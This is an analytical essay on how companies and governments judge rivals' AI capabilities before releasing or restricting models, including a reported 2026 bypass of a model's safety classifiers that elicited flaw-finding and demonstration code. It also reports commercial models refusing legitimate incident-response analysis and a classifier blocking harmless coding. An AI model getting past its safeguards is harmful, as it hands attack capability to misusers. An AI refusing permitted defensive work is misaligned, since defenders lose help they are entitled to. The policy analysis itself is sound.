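A company also has to estimate a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, though it often struggles to measure its own. Concluding that the competitor is dangerous would let the company save money and release sooner, so it has a reason to accept weak evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that if companies counted models they only expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it thought the others would. Anthropic's 2025 wording came close to counting such models, since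 it covered a competitor that was only about to pass a threshold.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor limits the damage, but safeguards can still decline gradually. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above those of its weakest competitor, and that competitor then weakens its own again, the first company can follow.

### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap vary with the test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, while Commey reports two by Britain's AI Security Institute.

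| Estimate | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Several tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| AI Security Institute, January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Well-known benchmarks | Less than a year |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The gap has probably narrowed, but the figures come from different tests, and the institute has not published a breakdown by model for 2025. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only how soon the best open developers catch up. A person who cannot train a model has to wait until one of those developers publishes its model.

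Commey therefore estimates separately what different people gain from a release. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*)

and this is also the chance that publication gives it something new. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year publication would make a difference to 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders. Amateur attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would nearly all gain. A developer can be right that foreign intelligence agencies already have a capability and still give it to thousands of people who do not.

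Some of those people cannot afford the hardware to run a large model. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. The larger gpt-oss model can run on one chip. Publishing K3 therefore helped governments and companies immediately, but most individuals would have to rent access. Whoever hosts the model for them has some chance to notice misuse, though Moonshot cannot make every host look for it.

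A break-in at Hugging Face that month showed how open models can help defenders. The company's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, an AI agent, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers. This is only one case, and the commercial providers could have arranged exceptions for people responding to an attack. But it supports Commey's point that withholding weights can delay defenders too.

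A company can profit from withholding a model's weights, which protects its subscription income, or from publishing them, which can undercut a competitor that charges for access. Claims about how much a release would add to what rivals can already do therefore need checking against tests like those that compared the open model Kimi K2.7 with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

### Distillation

A rival can also gain part of a closed model's ability without getting its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

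Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. An earlier Reuters review found that military researchers had also trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

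Distillation makes it harder to say whether a rival has a capability. A rival that distills a leading model gains some of that model's capabilities, but distillation cannot reproduce all of them, and the rival may be unable to develop the next advance itself. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

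If Chinese open models were trained on the outputs of American ones, they are only a few months behind partly because American companies had already sold access. The lag is then a poor guide to how long Chinese developers would need without that access. This weakens any argument by an American company that publishing its weights would add little because the lag is short.

Nobody has established how much of the catching up is due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that distillation is common, but they cannot show how much it contributed, because a paper describing 10,750 examples does not measure how much worse the model would have been without them.

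The distinction matters most for models that a company has not yet offered to the public. Rivals can collect few answers from a model that only trusted customers can use, so they may take longer to match it than the four to seven months measured for models on general sale.

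## Restricting Claude Mythos and Fable, April to June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, arguing that rivals did not yet have this capability. In June the US government restricted two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic defended Fable by showing that other companies' models could already do what had prompted the complaint.

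### Project Glasswing

On April 7 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had similar models. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public.

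Anthropic thought Mythos was furthest ahead in writing exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that public models were already "extremely competent" at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits would not necessarily have worked against a real user.

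Anthropic could describe few of the flaws Mythos had found because more than 99% of them were still unpatched. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a document but nobody can turn back into the document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. This method keeps the contents secret until publication, but until then readers can't check whether the document contains anything.

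Restricting the model helped only if the partners could repair flaws before rivals caught up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. By then, checking, reporting and repairing flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic's policy is to publish details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it. That would leave time to spare if rivals were six months behind, but the 135 days begin only once somebody has checked and reported the flaw.

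### Forecasts of when rivals would catch up

In April Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but gave no date. Logan Graham, who leads the company's security testing for Glasswing, predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" compared with newer models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

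Anthropic's forecasts became more specific in late spring. On May 22, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models at Mythos's level to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have such models, also in 6 to 12 months. The forecasts differ because a company can have a model without offering it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Together, they span late November 2026 to early June 2027. Rob Joyce gave a similar forecast of 6 to 18 months.

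Anthropic published little evidence for its range, but one of its findings points to a short lead. Carlini and colleagues reported that nobody had explicitly trained Mythos to attack software. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. All the leading AI companies are working on those, so a rival could reach the same level without copying Anthropic or trying to develop that skill. Differential cryptanalysis, by contrast, stayed secret for so long partly because outsiders needed a particular idea to find it.

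An outside estimate also suggests a lead of months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index and fitted a trend to leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If the trend continued, leading models would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, close to the early end of Anthropic's range. But the 90% confidence interval for the lead was 3 to 13 months, which would put that date between July 2026 and May 2027.

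### How close GPT-5.5 came

Within weeks of the April announcement, OpenAI had a model that matched some of Mythos's results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on two simulated networks. One represents a company, and a complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other includes an industrial control system. The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from Epoch AI, and the other figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

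| Simulation | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Never completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 therefore matched the first version of Mythos on the company network but fell short of the later one, the version Anthropic's partners received. With only ten attempts each, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if both models really succeeded 45% of the time. But the later Mythos also did better on the second network, which no model had completed before.

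The two models performed almost equally on shorter tasks. AISI tested them on six tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. With a limited computing budget, Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. Tests this easy for both models cannot show which is better. The simulated networks were also easier than real ones, because they had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

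The gap was wider in writing exploits. Outside researchers built one test from 41 old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos took full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did it twice with special software around it. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend and Mythos seven months ahead. It said some early comparisons had shown the two as equals because they used the earlier version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

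XBOW, a company that tests security by attacking its customers' systems, compared how often Mythos and GPT-5.5 found flaws. A chart reproduced by The Decoder gives Mythos about 11 finds for every miss and GPT-5.5 about 7.5, which means they found about 92% and 88% of the flaws. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker with GPT-5.5 and a reasonable budget could therefore have found most of the flaws Mythos found, but would have had much more trouble than an attacker with Mythos in breaking into well-protected software.

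### Searching for the same flaws with open models

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security tools, tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's publicised findings. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tested spotted one of Mythos's best-known finds, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Another small model worked out the main steps of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

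AISLE isolated the relevant code before showing it to the models. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models also received a description of the flaw to look for and hints about its type. The test therefore showed that small models could recognise a flaw when somebody pointed to it.

Anthropic's costs show how much it helps to know which code to examine. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found the famous flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A rival who does not know where to look therefore has to pay for the whole search, not just the $50 run that a tester has to reproduce after isolating the right code.

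AISLE answered part of this objection with a second experiment. Its *System Over Model* describes a program that searches an entire codebase without anyone choosing the passages. The program found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. It also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence than the old flaw because nobody could have given the models hints about them.

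Still, an attacker must exploit a flaw as well as find it. Mythos had also written an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that gave a stranger on the network complete control of the computer. AISLE's results support the view that many people could already find such flaws in spring 2026, but they do not show that small models could write exploits like that one.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Developers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos probably had an advantage in this part of the work because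 it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

### The export order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. A week earlier Anthropic had written that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would need safeguards that it had not built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either.

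Amazon researchers then reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify some software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them. On Friday, June 12, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered even foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

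The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

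The second ground makes sense only if the models would give those services something they did not already have. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but knew of no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

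### The replication test

Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested on the one demonstration could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

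Kimi mattered most to the argument about foreign rivals, because it is Chinese as well as open. A Chinese intelligence service could run Kimi on its own computers and get the reported behaviour, whatever Anthropic did with Fable. So *q*, the chance that a rival already had the capability, was practically one for that behaviour.

The test has weaknesses. Anthropic ran it while trying to get a product back on sale, although it named the models, so Amazon and the government could use the report to repeat the comparison. Anthropic also said that the flaws were already known, and Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in April that a model may recall a published flaw instead of discovering it. The same doubt applies to Fable. If Fable was only recalling the flaws, Amazon's report was weak evidence of a dangerous ability.

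A task that every model can do doesn't measure how far ahead the best model is. On a separate set of simulated attacks cited by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. The replication test showed that the reported behaviour added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, but it didn't test whether someone might extend the bypass to the abilities that only Mythos had.

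Suppose there was a 5% chance that someone could extend it, rivals were nine months from having those abilities, and early access would cause 100 units of harm a year. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.75 × 100, or 3.75. That figure doesn't depend on how many models can reproduce Amazon's findings. Officials who thought the chance was 50% would put the harm at 37.5. The two sides may therefore have disagreed more about how well Fable's safeguards worked than about what rivals could do.

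Anthropic argued that the chance was low because of how it built those safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would reach only harmless material. Before the launch, testers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and found none. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

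### The open letter and the government's silence

On June 14 dozens of cybersecurity experts wrote to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. More than 100 people had later signed the letter, according to SC Media.

The two parts of this complaint are in some tension. Defenders could have switched to other models and lost little if those models could do everything that mattered. But if Fable and Mythos 5 were much better, attackers who got past the safeguards would have gained something too. Both parts of the letter can be right only if the safeguards stopped attackers while letting defenders do useful work. That was clearest for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen, and less clear for Fable, which also blocked a good deal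 of legitimate security work.

The government did not publicly answer the experts' case. In the days after the order, it had not published the order's text, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials may have had secret evidence that foreign agencies were trying to use the models, or they may have reacted to Amazon's report before anyone had compared Fable with its competitors. Outsiders could not tell which, just as they could not check the government's secret assessment of foreign encryption in the 1990s.

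The silence also encouraged some people to speculate that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This weakens the theory only a little, because a request is milder than an order to a company whose model is already on sale.

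### How the controls ended

Also on June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable stayed restricted, although it had stronger safeguards. This suggests officials were worried less about how capable the models were than about unknown people getting past Fable's safeguards, since they had approved the organisations that would use Mythos 5.

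The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable even harder to use for defence.

By Anthropic's account, this repair protected hardly anyone, because people could get the same behaviour from at least eight other models. It probably did more to show officials that the company could fix a bypass quickly, and it let them withdraw the order without admitting a mistake. Lutnick said in a public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. He did not say whether the government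 accepted the comparison with other models, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the replication test persuaded anyone.

Lutnick also got Anthropic to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models, and the department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also agreed to join the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

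Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale measures how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to use, how easily others could find it, and how much more it lets a user do than existing tools. The last measure is a test of marginal risk, so the same bypass would score lower on it each time a competitor released a better model.

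### Whether Anthropic's two claims were consistent

Both claims suited Anthropic when it made them. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive, and some critics dismissed the April restriction as publicity, but the restriction also meant forgoing general sales and giving away a lot of computing time. In June the company had lost a product that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so it badly needed the reported behaviour to be ordinary. AISI and Epoch AI, which do not sell competing models, found that Mythos was ahead on the hardest attacks. Epoch AI and AISLE also found that weaker models were already good at finding flaws, which supports the June claim.

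Anthropic answered that the two claims were about different things. It said Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Fable had the same abilities, but its safeguards kept users from accessing them, and the reported bypass "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The company had drawn this distinction before June. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that public models were already good at finding flaws and that the great advance was in exploiting them.

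The company's public announcement that month was less careful. It gave the thousands of flaws Mythos had found as much prominence as the exploits, so readers could easily have concluded that finding flaws was itself a rare ability. In April Anthropic emphasised what only Mythos could do, and in June a task that any recent model could do. Neither account was false, but someone who heard only one would have had a poor idea of which capabilities rivals had.

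It is harder to tell whether rivals could already match the demonstration in Amazon's report, because writing exploits was the ability Anthropic had called exceptional. Cheng and colleagues distinguish code that only triggers a flaw from an exploit that takes control of a computer. All the models in one of their tests could write code that triggers a flaw. Since even Haiku could produce the demonstration, it was probably closer to that kind of code. However, Mayer Brown cites public reports that the complaint to the government concerned working exploits and previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic described the flaws as known and minor.

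The claim that Fable gave attackers nothing new is also true only while its safeguards work. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal bypass eventually, and Fable's users could then get much of what Mythos 5 offers. The harm would depend on how far behind rivals were then. If someone found a bypass three months after the release, and rivals needed nine months to build a model as good, attackers would get those capabilities six months early. If the safeguards lasted a year, attackers would gain almost nothing, because they could already use a rival's model. Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up within 6 to 12 months therefore made Glasswing look urgent in the spring and also made Fable look less risky in June.

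## How often the estimates were wrong, and whom the errors served

Anthropic's forecast that rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months suited Anthropic, but the range runs to June 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. Most of the older estimates can be judged by now. In the table below, "too low" means the estimator thought a rival had less than it did, or would get it later than it did, and "too high" means the opposite. The table includes one case not discussed earlier, in which, according to a War on the Rocks review of Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*, American intelligence eventually concluded, correctly, that Germany was well behind in the race for an atomic bomb.

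| Who estimated | Claim | What proved true | Error | Whom the answer suited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French physicists, 1939 | German physicists already understood chain reactions | They did | None | The French, who wanted to publish |
| British air defence chiefs, 1942 | Germany would learn radar jamming from British foil | Germany had tested foil since 1941 | Too low | The air defence chiefs |
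| American intelligence, wartime | German war gases were much like other countries' | Germany had tabun | Too low | Nobody obvious |
| Ambros, 1943 | The Allies probably knew of tabun | They did not | Too high | The Allies |
| American intelligence, wartime | Germany was well behind in building a bomb | It was | None | Nobody obvious |
| Bush and Conant, 1944 | Soviet bomb in 3 or 4 years | Almost 5 years | Too high | Bush and Conant, who wanted to share information |
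| Groves, 1945 | Soviet bomb in 15 to 20 years | Almost 4 years | Too low | Groves, who wanted to keep the monopoly |
| CIA, 1948 | Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low | Nobody obvious |
| NSA, 1970s | Rivals did not know differential cryptanalysis | Nobody published it until 1990, but Soviet knowledge is unknown | Unresolved | The NSA |
| Judge Warren, 1979 | Morland's article could speed up a foreign hydrogen bomb | No known case | Unresolved | The government |
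| Walker, 1994 | Foreign companies sold many encryption products | Later surveys found even more | None | The software companies that commissioned the survey |
| Bureau of Export Administration, 1998 | Claims of widespread foreign availability were "inaccurate" | A survey had counted 656 products in 29 countries | Too low | The bureau and the NSA |
| NSA, until 2017 | Nobody else would find the EternalBlue flaw (implied) | Someone took the exploit, but there is no sign that anyone found the flaw | Unresolved | The NSA |
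| OpenAI, 2019 | Others could reproduce GPT-2 | They could | None | OpenAI, which wanted to publish |
| American officials, 2025 | Huawei could make a few million 910C chips in 2026 | Probably fewer, but there is no final count | Unresolved | Nvidia and the US government |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Many rivals would reach Mythos's level in 6 to 12 months | The range is still open | Unresolved | Anthropic |
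| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other models could do what Amazon had reported | Eight models produced the demonstration | None | Anthropic |

Of the twelve settled estimates, five were right, five were too low and two were too high. Two of these verdicts are less certain than the rest, because the bureau may have had secret evidence that most foreign encryption was poor, and because Anthropic ran the June comparison itself.

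### Why the table gives no general error rate

The proportions depend on which estimates one includes. The share that were too low would rise from five in twelve to nine in sixteen if one added the forecasts of a Soviet bomb by Szilard, by Bethe and Seitz, by Compton, and by President Truman. Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

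Famous failures are also easier to find than routine successes. Suppose officials make 100 estimates and get 20 of them wrong. If historians hear about half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will know of ten failures and four successes. They would then conclude that officials are wrong 71% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

Correct decisions to keep a secret are especially hard to find, because agencies have little reason to reveal them. Even if the secret comes out later, outsiders may not be able to tell whether secrecy held a rival back or the rival never looked for the capability. Only one settled estimate in the table correctly judged that a rival lacked something. It concerned Germany's bomb, and the Allies could confirm it because they captured the laboratories.

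Intelligence agencies could reduce this problem by keeping records of how their estimates turned out. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that American agencies did not do this systematically, and argued that they could without changing how analysts work.

### Studies of large numbers of estimates

Some researchers have scored whole sets of estimates rather than just famous ones. In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes. Bollfrass cites their article in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (2021) as evidence of a tendency to overestimate, with some underestimates.

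*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that appears to be a first version of the research, covered 16 of the 25 states suspected of having tried to build nuclear weapons. It found many more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates, and attributed this mainly to the influence of policy. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago magazine article, Montgomery had by 2010 counted nine overestimates among 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

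Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, give a much more favourable impression. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. On average they were too cautious, giving nearly certain events a probability of 75% or 90%.

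Mandel and Barnes left out the roughly 16% of forecasts that had no number, and about a fifth of the rest because they had no clear outcome. Counting either group as fifty-fifty guesses, or giving partial credit for unclear outcomes, made the overall score only slightly worse. Barnes used to work for the agency they studied (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*), but two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes. A follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

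The two studies' results differ because they measured different things. Montgomery and Mount looked at weapons programmes that governments were hiding, often for many years. The Canadian analysts mostly forecast events within about a year, and others could usually see later whether those events had happened. The nuclear study also gave each country one score, so a single mistake about Libya could decide that country's score however many sound reports the analysts wrote. Because it covered states suspected of seeking the bomb, it left out many correct judgments that a country was not interested. An official considering whether to release a secret usually needs to know what a rival is hiding, so the Canadian figure of 94% is probably too optimistic.

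In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored individual American judgments about whether countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them. Close to 80% of the 199 testable judgments from 1957 to 1966 were correct. Another 54 were too vague to score because they used words like "could" or "might".

The analysts improved greatly over time, which the overall average does not show. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, they were right 39% of the time in 1957 and 92% in 1960. In 1957 and 1958 together they were right 49% of the time. By the appendix's figures, always predicting that a country would not seek the bomb would have been right about 58% of the time. From 1960 to 1966 the analysts were right 87% of the time, against about 64% for that simple rule. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. New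 spy satellites probably don't explain it, because most of the improvement was in estimates about allies that the satellites did not target.

Bollfrass compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies habitually exaggerated only where they expected an arms race. They usually described a country's current capabilities accurately but were much worse at predicting what it would do next. This suggests that officials should trust estimates of what a rival has today more than estimates of its lead time. But India did not hide its nuclear facilities, so current capabilities may be much harder to judge in a secret programme.

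Overestimates dominate the studies of American nuclear intelligence, while underestimates are more common in the table. The purpose of an estimate may explain part of the difference. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Cold War analysts sometimes leaned toward the most plausible worst case because they thought an overestimate would lead only to excessive insurance. Assuming that a rival has a weapon is cautious in defence planning, but an official who relies on an estimate made that way when deciding what to disclose may wrongly conclude that release is harmless.

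### Telling self-interest from error

Rovner (2007), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines politicization as manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences. Outsiders can seldom prove manipulation, but they can often answer three questions about an estimate:

1. Did it change when policy changed, without new evidence?
2. Did its author gain from the answer?
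3. Did its author keep the evidence from people able to check it?

Montgomery thought that American estimates of North Korea's programme "seem to track policy closely". In the early 2000s, as relations worsened, officials began warning that North Korea was enriching uranium as well as making plutonium. But they also had new evidence, since Pakistan appeared to have supplied centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American experts a modern enrichment plant. Officials may have exaggerated how far the work had got in 2002, but they were right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment. So an estimate that changes with policy deserves suspicion but may still be correct.

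The fact that people gain from an estimate is an even weaker sign that it is wrong. In the table, four of the five correct estimates and four of the seven wrong ones suited the people who made them or those who paid them. Software companies, for example, wanted to show that foreigners sold encryption, and they were correct. These estimates are too few to show whether people with a stake in the answer are generally less accurate, but they are a good reason to check such people's claims instead of dismissing them.

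Withholding evidence does more damage because it prevents others from correcting the estimate. The senators who heard Groves's forecast could not question it properly because they did not know about the uranium monopoly. The government had real security reasons for hiding the monopoly and the NSA's analysis of foreign encryption. People who cannot see the evidence should give the estimate less weight, even when the secrecy is justified.

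The Bureau of Export Administration does worst on these questions. Its conclusion stayed the same from 1998 to 2001 even though its account of foreign capability changed, it was defending its own controls, and the evidence on quality was secret. Anthropic's June comparison does badly only on whether the company stood to gain from the result. Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison, and its result agreed with what the company had written in April.

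### Procedures for making better estimates

Surveys work best for products that anyone can buy, because other people can repeat the survey and easily expose an inflated count. But the encryption surveys of the 1990s relied on the same list of products and tested almost none of them. Congress would have learned more if someone had bought 30 of the products at random and tried to break them than from another 149 names on the list.

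A replication test measures performance directly, but it is realistic only if the testers get no hints. The Nth Country Experiment met that condition but took three years, which is longer than most officials can wait. AISLE's search of a whole codebase is a reasonable compromise between realism and speed.

Outside review can expose secret evidence to criticism without publishing it. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers had the drafts two weeks before publication, whereas GAO examined the supercomputer thresholds two years after they took effect. The result also depends on who chooses the reviewers. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of hawkish outside experts, write its own assessment of Soviet strength. The Wilson Center traces the dispute to 1960 and reports that earlier reforms of the estimates had come partly from policymakers who wanted them to be closer to their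 policy needs.

Better organisation may also help. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany's bomb project because Groves controlled the effort centrally. But Groves then made one of the worst forecasts of the Soviet bomb, so central control is not enough without good access to the other side.

Agencies can also ask their questions more carefully. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the researcher, Jeffrey Friedman, asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others the reverse. The two groups' average answers added up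 to more than 100%, so officials were too ready to accept whichever statement they were given.

An official who asks only "How likely is it that China has this?" may therefore get too high an answer. The official could check by asking other analysts how likely it is that China lacks it. If the average answers were 65% and 55%, they would add up to 120%, and the official would know that the wording was affecting them.

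Checking forecasts against outcomes can also correct excessive caution. When Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian forecasts less cautious, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between forecast and actual frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warned other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts. A badly wrong estimate can still do well on other measures of success. Riehle (2025) explains in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that agencies also ask whether analysts followed professional standards and whether their work influenced a decision.

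### The American satellite rule

A government can also decide what evidence will settle the question before it knows which company will benefit. The United States did this for private satellites that take pictures of the Earth, which need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. NOAA used to impose permanent restrictions after private discussions with other agencies. In 2019 it proposed sorting satellites by how much they threatened national security, and companies objected that nearly all satellites would count as high-risk.

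NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) instead sorts satellites by whether comparable images are already available, a test that several commenters and an advisory committee had suggested.

| Tier | Who already offers comparable images | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone without an American licence, such as a foreign company | Basic legal conditions only |
| 2 | Only companies with American licences | Must also limit imaging when the government orders it, and get the owner's consent before photographing another satellite in detail |
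| 3 | Nobody | As for tier 2, plus any temporary conditions that the Defense or State Department considers necessary |

NOAA explained the change with the example of radar satellites. American licences did not allow images with detail finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres. The restriction sent customers abroad without keeping the finer images from them. NOAA added that if it loosened the rules only after foreign companies caught up, American companies could at best match them.

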